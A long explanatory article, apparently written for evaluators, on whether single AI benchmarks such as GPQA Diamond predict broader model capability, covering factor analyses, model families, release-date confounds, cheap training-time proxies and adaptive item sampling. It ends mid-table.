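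### A separate factor for creativity

These surveys all rely mostly on tests with a correct answer, whereas *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) looked at creative tasks. It ran 83 models on 67 datasets and averaged the results into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and every domain had a loading of at least 0.87. The 81.5% figure is so high partly because averaging many datasets into each domain cancels out much of what is specific to a single dataset.

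Reasoning ability, as measured by analogy puzzles, explains only part of the agreement between the six creativity domains. Beaty and colleagues gave the models puzzles in shuffled alphabets, which a model can't solve by remembering familiar sequences, and removed from the creativity scores whatever the puzzle scores could predict. Alpha, which measures how consistently the domains agree on a scale up to 1, fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, equivalent to a drop in the average correlation between domains from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The factor also appeared when they used only datasets scored by a formula, so it doesn't come from the AI judges that scored some of the others.

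Creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the analogy puzzles and 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Both are lower than the median correlation between different categories in Epoch AI's matrix. Testing a model's metaphors would predict how well it writes stories much better than testing its general knowledge. Finding a single factor in one set of tests therefore doesn't guarantee that those tests predict performance outside the set.

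### Which benchmarks track the rest best

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, had the highest loading in the analysis of 156 models. For each other benchmark, the table also shows the correlation with GPQA Diamond that a one-factor model implies, which is the product of the two benchmarks' loadings.

| Benchmark | Content | Loading | Implied correlation with GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
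| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 0.943 | |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 0.87 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | 0.922 | 0.87 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 0.82 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 | 0.81 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 0.834 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 0.825 | 0.78 |
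| τ-Bench | Customer service with tools | 0.818 | 0.77 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 0.768 | 0.72 |

τ-Bench and Terminal-Bench, which both require the model to act, have two of the four lowest loadings. Humanity's Last Exam may have the lowest because weak models can answer almost none of it, so their scores differ little.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide some independent support for GPQA Diamond. They searched for the five benchmarks that best predict a model's other scores and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the programming contests on Codeforces, and ARC-AGI-1. The median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which shared only GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro with the first, had an error of 4.55 points. They selected the best five and measured the error on the same table, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Humanity's Last Exam was included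 despite its low loading because a good set needs tests that differ from each other, a benefit that a single proxy can't provide.

In Ilić and Gignac's data, the best measure of the general factor was a set of just 53 multiple-choice questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics, with a loading of 0.96. A set of 41 elementary mathematics questions correlated with the other tests at only 0.35 to 0.65, so mathematical content alone was not enough to make a set a good measure.

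The test with the highest loading on the general factor isn't always the one that agrees best with the others. The 53 mathematics questions had an average correlation of 0.76 with the other 11 tests, while a set of health questions averaged 0.83. The health questions had the higher average because the battery contained several other tests of knowledge and reading, which shared the second factor with them. An evaluator who wants to predict results on a particular suite should therefore choose the proxy that best predicts that suite, even if another has a higher loading.

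GPQA Diamond has the best record of any single benchmark in these surveys, but it is becoming less useful. Krakauer fitted a growth curve to the best scores over time and estimated that they would level off at about 92%. Near that level, the benchmark can no longer rank the leading models.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the scores missing. All 28 pairwise correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive, averaging 0.82. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance.

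Krakauer then divided the models by release date. The component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% for those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise in reasoning, code or tool use, after a period when they had all trained bigger models on more data. For models released after September 2024, the component explained 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, but that calculation used only four models.

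The fall from 92% to 77% is weak evidence, because each period had only seven models with complete scores. In Krakauer's simulations with seven models, five unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component of about 58% one time in twenty. No second factor passed the test in any period with enough data to run it. The earlier period was also twice as long as the later one and included the weakest of all 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat. Range restriction could therefore account for some of the fall even if developers had not specialised.

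A similar problem affects the most surprising number in the paper, a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro. Krakauer takes this to mean that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, and early models have no scores on it, so the comparison leaves out the models that were bad at both. Most of the newer models that remain do well on HumanEval, so small differences decide their order. The five-benchmark analysis covers more models and doesn't include MMLU-Pro. In that analysis, HumanEval correlated as strongly with the first component as the other tests did.

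This is still a problem for anyone who used HumanEval as a proxy. Even with the same questions, it could have predicted general ability well among 2023 models and been nearly useless among later ones.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by subtracting the first component from every score and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer reads as a sign of trade-offs. But the subtraction alone would produce about that average. When five tests contribute about equally to the component, each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above average on one test has to be below average on others. The expected average correlation is therefore −0.25, whether or not the models trade one skill for another.

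The pattern of the remaining correlations may be more informative than their average. MATH, a set of competition problems, still correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, correlated with HumanEval (0.53). This suggests some narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as in Spearman's data on Latin and French.

### Release dates, computing power and missing scores

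The wide spread of release dates in these surveys raises all the correlations. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Nearly any test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench has scores only for models released since December 2024, so its ranking could much more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

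Krakauer estimated the size of this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. With the trend removed, the average correlation among the five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations were still positive.

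The higher correlation applies when an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is closer to GPT-4 or to GPT-5, because the trend over time helps to tell them apart. An evaluator comparing models released in the same month can't use that trend and should expect a correlation nearer the lower figure. Even the lower figure may be too high for comparing the leading models, because developers often release large and small models at about the same time, and adjusting for release date doesn't remove differences in size.

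Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size is the main problem. Factor analysis was designed for people, who don't differ tenfold in their number of neurons. Applied to language models, it tends to produce a dominant factor that largely reflects the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, which in turn affect scores, with some measurement error. On a large set of leaderboard results, it fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared.

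Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count correlated at 0.54 with their general factor, so it accounts for less than a third of the factor's variance. This suggests that parameter count can't be the whole explanation. But developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of data, and so use very different amounts of total computation. A factor that reflected total computation would therefore correlate only moderately with size.

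Missing scores are another problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but had scores for only 7.6% of the combinations. They raised that to 23.3% by dropping models and benchmarks with few results, which left mostly popular models on popular benchmarks. Their finding that two factors explain over 90% of the variance comes from the parts of the score table with no missing scores, where unusual models and benchmarks are least likely to appear.

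Some of the missing scores may also make benchmarks appear to agree more than they do. Many public scores come from developers, who can choose not to publish a result on which their model did badly. If they leave it out, the table lacks the uneven results that would have lowered the correlations. But few people run old, weak models on new, hard tests, which narrows the range of models on those tests and weakens their correlations with other tests.

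Selective reporting is much less of a concern when one organisation runs all the tests, as happened with the leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac used and with the creativity datasets. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the leaderboard and 81.5% in the creativity datasets, so missing scores can't fully explain the agreement between benchmarks. But in both cases the models still differed widely in size, and running every test on every model doesn't correct for that.

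## How the agreement changes within model families and at different scales

Benchmarks agree much less about models of similar strength, which evaluators often have to compare, than about models in general. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) calculated Kendall correlations between over 40 benchmarks, both for models drawn at random and for neighbours in the ranking, such as the third to the seventh. For the same number of models, neighbours gave a lower correlation, and the gap was widest in small groups. The top three models were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

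Range restriction would produce this result, but so would noise. If a benchmark can't reliably separate its top three models, its ranking of them won't reliably match another benchmark's. An evaluator can reduce noise by adding questions or repeating the run, but if the models have different strengths, more questions will only make the disagreement clearer. Running the proxy twice helps to distinguish noise from real differences in strengths. If the leading models swap places between runs, the proxy is too noisy to rank them.

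Agreement also depends on the choice of models and reference benchmark. Perlitz and colleagues found that the correlation between Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were included. In a random set of 20 models, Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.87 with MT-Bench but at only 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six standard tests, even though people had used all three to measure overall quality.

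Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several reference benchmarks, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and judging each correlation against those of other benchmarks instead of a fixed cut-off. Together, these steps reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, another version of the paper, makes the same recommendations. Randomly sampling the full range of models gives a stable estimate, but benchmarks agree more easily on models that differ widely in ability. Someone choosing between two leading models needs the correlation among closely ranked models, which they advise reporting separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20.

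The agreement is also weaker among models from one release period. METR's time horizons and FrontierMath scores correlate highly across all models, but Epoch AI notes that current models differ on them.

### Families that use computing power differently

A model family is a set of models that a developer trains in much the same way at different sizes, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) asked whether the same relationship between capabilities and scores holds across families. They collected results for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages.

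The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family, a model's position on a component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used to train it:

capability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families. Within families, the line fit the first component with an R² above 0.9. A second equation converts the three capabilities into a score on another task, using an S-shaped curve with the same weights for every family.

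Suppose two model families each gain one unit of capability for every tenfold increase in compute, but the second is half a unit higher at any given amount of compute. The first family needs about three times as much compute to match the second. Ruan and colleagues use the same kind of conversion to express any model's capability as the amount of compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

The steady rise within families also means ranking one family correctly is weak evidence for a proxy. Almost any task of suitable difficulty will rank the three Llama 2 models by size, and a random ranking would match that order one time in six. Comparing models of the same size from different families is a harder test.

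Ruan and colleagues also tested whether results from weak models could be used to predict those of strong ones. They fitted their equations to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. Earlier researchers had called the tasks "emergent" because performance seemed to jump suddenly at a certain model size. The capability scores predicted these results much better than training compute did. The curves also extrapolated well to models released after the paper first appeared, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

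The results of much weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two agent benchmarks. The programming benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions, which suggests that a programming proxy would have worked fairly well for those early agents. But the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

These results support using benchmark scores across families, though not necessarily a single score. Ruan and colleagues needed three dimensions, and a single proxy score can't separate them. A model trained mainly on code and a general-purpose model could get the same score on a programming proxy while differing widely in general knowledge.

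Model families with similar compute budgets often perform differently because their developers prepared the data and trained the models differently, so a single scaling law usually fails across families. *Sloth* (2024) estimates a few hidden skills that all families share and uses them to predict how larger models in a family will do on benchmarks and on tasks involving coding and emotional intelligence.

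### The component that looked like Claude

Differences between developers also appear in Burnham's principal component analysis for Epoch AI. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. When a model had results at several reasoning settings, he kept the best one on each benchmark. He transformed the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, then filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar results.

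The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.29 for the code-editing test Aider polyglot, 0.28 for a set of competition mathematics problems and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. The lowest of the 12 listed weights was 0.19, for FrontierMath's hardest problems (Tier 4).

The main component explains half the variance in Burnham's data, less than the 66% to 90% that other researchers found in theirs. One likely reason is that Burnham's benchmarks are more varied, with games, videos and desktop computer tasks alongside the usual questions. If every benchmark contributed equally to a component of this size and nothing else linked them, any two would correlate at about 0.5. For a new proxy, 0.5 is a more cautious starting estimate than the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's correlation matrix.

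The second component contrasts two groups of benchmarks. Burnham gives these as the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
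| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham named the component "Claudiness" after a colleague saw these weights and said it was Claude. The five highest-scoring models were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring were GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, two versions of GPT-4o and o4-mini. These five are all OpenAI models, so the component could equally describe a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

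The component was barely larger than one from random data, and Burnham's method of filling in missing scores may have exaggerated it. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, so a filled-in score can copy the family's pattern. Successive versions of one developer's model also provide less evidence than the same number of independent models.

If the pattern is real, an agentic proxy will overrate Claude relative to OpenAI's models, and a proxy drawn from hard mathematics will underrate it. Suppose a mathematics proxy puts every Claude model four points too low on the Epoch index. It would still rank the Claude models correctly against each other, but a Claude model with a true index of 152 would appear to score 148, behind an OpenAI model at 150. A proxy can therefore rank each developer's models correctly and still misrank models from different developers.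 Testing more models from the same two companies wouldn't remove the error.

The second component is more informative about operating computers than about writing code. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* studies coding and mathematics more directly. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs as well in mathematics as expected for a model with a general index of 160.

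Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applied this method to Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, scored higher on the software engineering index than on the general index. They scored lower on the mathematics index, but for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap had shrunk to less than a point. These gaps probably understate the differences between fields, because the general index includes the same software and mathematics benchmarks. Some estimates also use only two benchmarks. Epoch AI scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the method can't show whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software.

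A month later, Claude was no longer weak in mathematics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had the top scores on a new version of FrontierMath, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, and Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. The new version corrected errors in 42% of the problems and raised scores generally, which may explain part of the rise since Opus 4.5.

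An evaluator who had learned from the older models to add a few points to Claude's results on a mathematics proxy would have overrated Fable 5. Such corrections depend on what a developer has been working on, so evaluators need to recheck them with each generation of models.

### Four axes and four clusters

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index scores each model on four abilities instead of one and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores better than a single index did.

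Only 6% of the possible scores were available, too few to determine the axes on their own. Repeated runs gave different answers until the analysis included two assumptions. The first was that human experts do at least as well as ordinary people on every skill. The second, which could be outweighed by the data, was that a new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. This second assumption builds in some agreement within families, so the result is less useful for testing whether families improve evenly.

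A separate analysis of Epoch AI's data sorted 27 benchmarks into four clusters by how similarly models ranked on them. Three clustering methods all grouped SWE-bench Verified with command-line tasks, website building, professional work and, surprisingly, chess puzzles. GPQA Diamond was grouped with competition mathematics and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Many of the hardest recent tests fell into a mixed group that included FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and METR's time horizons.

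This mixed group may partly reflect which models were tested on each benchmark. The analysis compared each model with the average of all models tested on the same benchmark. On an old benchmark, that average includes many weak models, so a strong model scores well above it. On a recent benchmark, the same model may be close to average. Two benchmarks could therefore look similar because similar models were tested on them, even if they require different skills.

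Burnham's second component, the four axes and the clusters all give some support to separating agentic work from answering science questions. But they place FrontierMath differently. Burnham's analysis contrasts its hardest tier with agentic tasks, the four-axis version groups it with scientific knowledge, and the clusters group it with visual puzzles and some of the agentic tests. The evidence for checking a proxy separately on agentic tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for any finer division.

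### Floors and ceilings

A proxy also needs the right level of difficulty. Weak models all score about as well as guessing on a test that is too hard, and strong models all score close to 100% on one that is too easy. In both cases, models with very different abilities can get similar scores, and chance can easily hide the small differences that remain.

The Epoch index's S-shaped curve can show how quickly this happens. If the invented benchmark from the first section, with difficulty 2 and slope 3, has 200 questions with four options each, random guessing scores 25%, so the expected score becomes 0.25 + 0.75σ(3(C − 2)). The error in estimated capability is approximately the random error in the score divided by the steepness of the curve.

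| Capability | Expected score | Typical error in estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 39% | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 63% | 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 86% | 0.07 |
| 3.0 | 96% | 0.13 |
| 3.5 | 99% | 0.26 |

The error stays at about 0.1 or less for capabilities between 1.5 and 2.8. This range is only slightly wider than the gap between the original GPT-4, which scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, which scores 2.65. Outside this range, the proxy can still identify a model as weak or strong but gives little information about how weak or strong it is. Using four times as many questions would halve the errors due to chance, but it wouldn't help with mistakes in the answer key, which matter most near the top of the scale.

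Epoch AI notes that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. This is true for leading models, but a test that separates them may be useless for small ones. Opus 4.5 found FrontierMath's hardest tier nearly impossible, but within months Fable 5 solved most of it, so an evaluator using that tier as a proxy would soon need a replacement.

### Cheap tests during training

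Developers use proxies to follow a model's progress during training because a full evaluation at every stage would take too much compute. Tests that require the model to write an answer are slow because it produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) tried two faster versions of four such tests. The multiple-choice version checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. The likelihood version measures only the probability of the correct answer.

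The study used eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each saved at several points during training. It correlated each model's scores on the cheap and original versions across these checkpoints, and also compared the models' rankings on the two versions.

| Original test | Multiple choice: progress | Multiple choice: ranking | Likelihood: progress | Likelihood: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
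| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | −0.43 |

Multiple choice worked reasonably well on all four tests. Likelihood worked only on GSM8K, where the answers include step-by-step solutions, and its correlations dropped sharply when Hangya and colleagues removed those steps. On TriviaQA, the probability the models assigned to the correct answers fell during training even as they got better at producing them. On average, these substitutes took about a thirty-fifth of the time of the original tests. For programming, the time fell from nearly two hours to under a minute, but for arithmetic, multiple choice only halved it.

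The rankings are less certain than they appear in the table. The significance levels the paper reports for them match a comparison of five models, not eight. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means one neighbouring pair swapped places.

A proxy that tracks one model's progress during training may still rank different models poorly. Hangya and colleagues also tried BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as a substitute for SQuAD. Its correlation with progress was 0.79, but its rank correlation across models was −0.30. Most scores rise during training, which produces agreement within a single run, much as scores agree in a survey of models released over a long period. MMLU did well as a substitute for TriviaQA on both measures, at 0.85 and 0.90.

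Random wrong answer options gave better results for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while plausible ones were slightly better for models with about 7 billion. Hangya and colleagues suggest that weak models make mistakes unrelated to the question, whereas stronger models make smaller errors that only plausible options can detect. They also tried to predict scores on the original tests from the proxy tests plus a few earlier results. On GSM8K, the rank correlation between predicted and real scores was only 0.48, which they attribute to scores staying below 0.2% for most of training.

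### Same size, different data

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, compared models of the same size. They trained models on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, once with 240 million parameters and once with 1 billion. At each size, all nine models trained on the same amount of text, so only the mixture differed. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning them to follow instructions.

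Much of the usual agreement between benchmarks disappeared. Within the commonsense category, the average correlation between benchmarks was negative at both sizes, so a mixture that improved one test often made another worse. A developer who chose training data by its effect on one commonsense test could therefore make the model worse at common sense overall. The science benchmarks agreed better. Their average correlation before fine-tuning was 0.24 at the smaller size and 0.50 at the larger, though these fell to −0.19 and 0.17 after fine-tuning.

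Fan and colleagues also measured how well a score before fine-tuning predicted the score on the same benchmark afterwards. The average correlation was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. The commonsense and science categories averaged above 0.5. Correlations for WiC and MultiRC, two tests of language understanding, stayed below 0.3, and two other benchmarks had negative correlations among the smaller models.

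With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the negative results for individual benchmarks, −0.31 and −0.34, could easily be chance. Models this small may also score close to guessing on some benchmarks, which would lower the correlations even if the underlying skills were related. The averages over many benchmarks are more convincing, though they depend on the same nine mixtures.

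The models' confidence, meaning the average probability they gave to their chosen answers, followed the opposite pattern. The correlation between confidence before and after fine-tuning was nearly 0.7 for the smaller models but about 0.4 for the larger ones. A proxy based on confidence could therefore look better than one based on accuracy for small models but worse for larger ones.

Small proxy models, like proxy tasks, can be poor guides to how a data choice will affect a large model. Compared with ordinary web text, training on text filtered for educational content raised accuracy on tests of logical inference between sentences by 5.0 percentage points at 240 million parameters, but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. On science questions, the same filter improved accuracy at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points. Fan and colleagues recommend testing data choices at more than one size before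 using them for a large model.

### Distilled models

Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger one, could make a proxy score overstate the student's broad capability. If those outputs are mostly worked solutions to mathematics problems, the student's score on a mathematics proxy may rise much more than its general knowledge or ability to act as an agent. The student would then match a larger model on the proxy but not on other tasks.

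The studies in this section offer only indirect evidence on whether proxy scores overstate the ability of distilled models. Ruan and colleagues included models from the Phi family, which trained on synthetic data (text generated by other models). Three dimensions still explained about 97% of the variance across all 77 models in the sample. But only a few of those were Phi models, and the eight benchmarks were popular ones whose subjects synthetic data could easily cover. A better test would pair each distilled model with an ordinary one that has the same proxy score, then compare them on tasks far from the distillation data. If the distilled models did consistently worse, evaluators would need a separate calibration for them.

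## Tests of prediction on new tasks and new models

Most of the evidence so far consists of correlations among scores that researchers already had, but an evaluator who uses a proxy has to predict a score that nobody has measured yet. Researchers can test how well a method does this by hiding some known scores, fitting the method to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden scores.

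Predicting scores on new tasks and models is a stricter test than correlation because a method can fit known scores well by luck. If an evaluator compares 18 unrelated benchmarks with a target on the same ten models, the highest correlation will typically be about 0.6 by chance, and it will disappear on new models. Correlation also doesn't reflect errors that affect every model equally, as in the earlier example of the tighter time limit.

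Holding out a task tests something different from holding out a model. Suppose an evaluator wants to predict scores on a new task, such as drafting contracts. A proxy can show a model's general capability, but not its skill at whatever is peculiar to contracts. If no model has tried the task, the evaluator also doesn't know how hard it is, so even a perfect estimate of general capability wouldn't give an expected score.

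A new model may be stronger than all the earlier ones or trained differently, even if the evaluator knows the tasks well. The line fitted to the five invented models in the first section predicts a full-suite score of 15 plus 0.64 times the proxy score. Even a perfect proxy score of 100 gives a prediction of only 79, so the line will underestimate any model that scores above 79 on the full suite.

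### Predicting METR's time horizons

Ho and colleagues used combined capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks. They fitted a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and kept the other 40% for validation. The combined estimates had an R² of 0.85, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.39 standard deviations. The median single benchmark had an R² of 0.62 and a typical error of 0.62 standard deviations.

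The comparison favours the index, but it rests on few models. Six single benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, though each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did. The index therefore had about 26 models, with roughly ten for validation. Another 20 of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, so Ho and colleagues left them out. A benchmark with exactly five would have had only two for validation, too few for R² to mean much.

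SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, a mixed set of regularly updated questions, both predicted less accurately than guessing the average. This is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, because many of METR's tasks also involve software. The small number of shared models may explain the result. A fairer test would compare the index with each benchmark on the same models, since a benchmark that covers only recent models spans a narrower range of capability.

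A good fit on a logarithmic scale can still leave large errors in hours. On Ho and colleagues' line, a 0.1 increase in estimated capability multiplies the predicted time horizon by about 1.45. Also, because the split was random, most validation models had closely related models in the fitting group. The test therefore mainly measures prediction on a new task and gives little evidence about prediction for a model stronger than any before it.

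### A few questions from many tasks

An evaluator could ask a few questions from each of many tasks instead of running one task. Metabench, an early version of this idea from 2025, uses item response theory to keep 3% of the items from six benchmarks while preserving the overall conclusions, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos. But those items come from the same benchmarks whose results they reproduce.

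Krumdick and colleagues used a few of a model's answers to predict its scores on other tasks. They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks, and repeatedly split the models at random into 55 for fitting and ten for testing. They gave their program all the answers from the 55 models but only a few from each of the ten. The program then predicted the ten models' scores on tasks for which it had none of their answers.

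The program chooses each item according to how much the answer should reveal. In the simplest version, which assumes a single ability, the information from an item is

α²p(1 − p)

where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly and α measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. An item that the model has a 50% chance of getting right gives about five times as much information as an equally sharp item with a 95% chance. After each answer, the program updates its estimate and chooses again. The best version tracks several abilities and picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions for the target tasks.

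The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and fell below 6 after 128. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because Krumdick and colleagues measured each true score on only 128 held-out items. For a model that gets half of them right, chance alone would produce an average error of about 3.5 points.

Choosing items well also greatly reduced token use. With random items, the program needed almost 400,000 tokens to get the error below 7 points. Choosing the most informative items reduced this to 141,000, and choosing those with the most information per expected token reduced it to 22,000. Choosing the items expected to use the fewest tokens worked much worse, because many of them provided little information.

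For a fixed number of items, the predictions generally improved when the items came from more tasks. Krumdick and colleagues did not directly compare items from several tasks with items from one fixed task using the same number of tokens, but the one-factor model allows a rough comparison. With 22,000 tokens, an evaluator could ask at least 180 questions from MMLU's miscellaneous section, which use about 120 tokens each. Suppose models' true scores on every task have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that luck affects each score as much as it would for a model that gets half the questions right.

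| Test | Correlation with the general factor |
|---|---|
| 180 questions from one task with a loading of 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 180 questions from one task with a loading of 0.8 | 0.79 |
| One question from each of 16 tasks with loadings of 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Four questions from each of 16 tasks with loadings of 0.8 | 0.92 |

Adding questions from one task reduces the effect of luck but not the task-specific component, so the correlation can never exceed the task's loading. A mixed sample averages out both, so an excellent single task predicts better than 16 mixed questions but worse than 64. At equal total cost, the mixed sample predicts better as long as each of its questions costs less than about three times as much as a question from the single task. Some tasks cost far more than that, which is why Krumdick and colleagues' adjustment for cost matters.

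A mixed sample takes more preparation, though, because the program needs a record of how dozens of earlier models answered every item, including the items in the target tasks. The target tasks were therefore new only to the ten test models, and the program already had data on how hard they were. This method has no basis for predicting results on a task that no model has tried.

Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, and nearly all the tasks were short questions with a right or wrong answer. In a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks, accuracy did not fall significantly when the model used reasoning. Long tasks, such as planning or extended tool use, remain untested and may depend on abilities that short questions don't measure.

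### How different a new task has to be

Krumdick and colleagues randomly divided 163 tasks that came from only 27 datasets, so one MMLU subject could be available for sampling while another was a target. This probably makes prediction easier. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared 32 models on 88 benchmarks and found that scores agreed more closely within a benchmark family or question format than across them. Scores on MMLU's history questions agreed more with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on a history test from outside MMLU.

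Fine-tuning may make models better at some formats, or their training data may have included several parts of the same benchmark family. Evaluators who want to know whether a multiple-choice proxy predicts broad ability should therefore test it against tasks in other formats and from other sources.

Wu and colleagues looked for a measure that depends less on format, and used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Low perplexity suggests that the model was trained on similar text. For each benchmark, they searched a large collection of web pages, books, code and other ordinary text for individual tokens on which the models that scored higher on that benchmark had lower perplexity.

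For each benchmark, the researchers kept the 1% of tokens most strongly related to it. They then built a regression one token at a time, adding whichever token improved the fit most and stopping when the improvement no longer justified the extra complexity. They call the selected tokens the benchmark's signature. The average correlation between signatures was 0.285 for benchmarks meant to test the same kind of skill and 0.087 for those meant to test different kinds, while question format and benchmark family made almost no difference. Coding overlapped least with other skills.

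A signature could be a proxy that takes very little compute, because the model only has to read some text, not answer questions. But choosing from so many tokens makes chance matches likely. With 32 models and a billion unrelated tokens, the best token would correlate with a benchmark at more than 0.8 by luck. Wu and colleagues' main results cover which benchmarks overlap, not how well the tokens predict the score of a model that wasn't used to choose them. An evaluator would need to test that before using a signature as a proxy.

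### Models stronger than the ones used for fitting

A prediction method can work well on models like those it was fitted to and fail on better ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from a small sample of the questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each.

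In one test, they fitted each method to a random 75% of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted each method to the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
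|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
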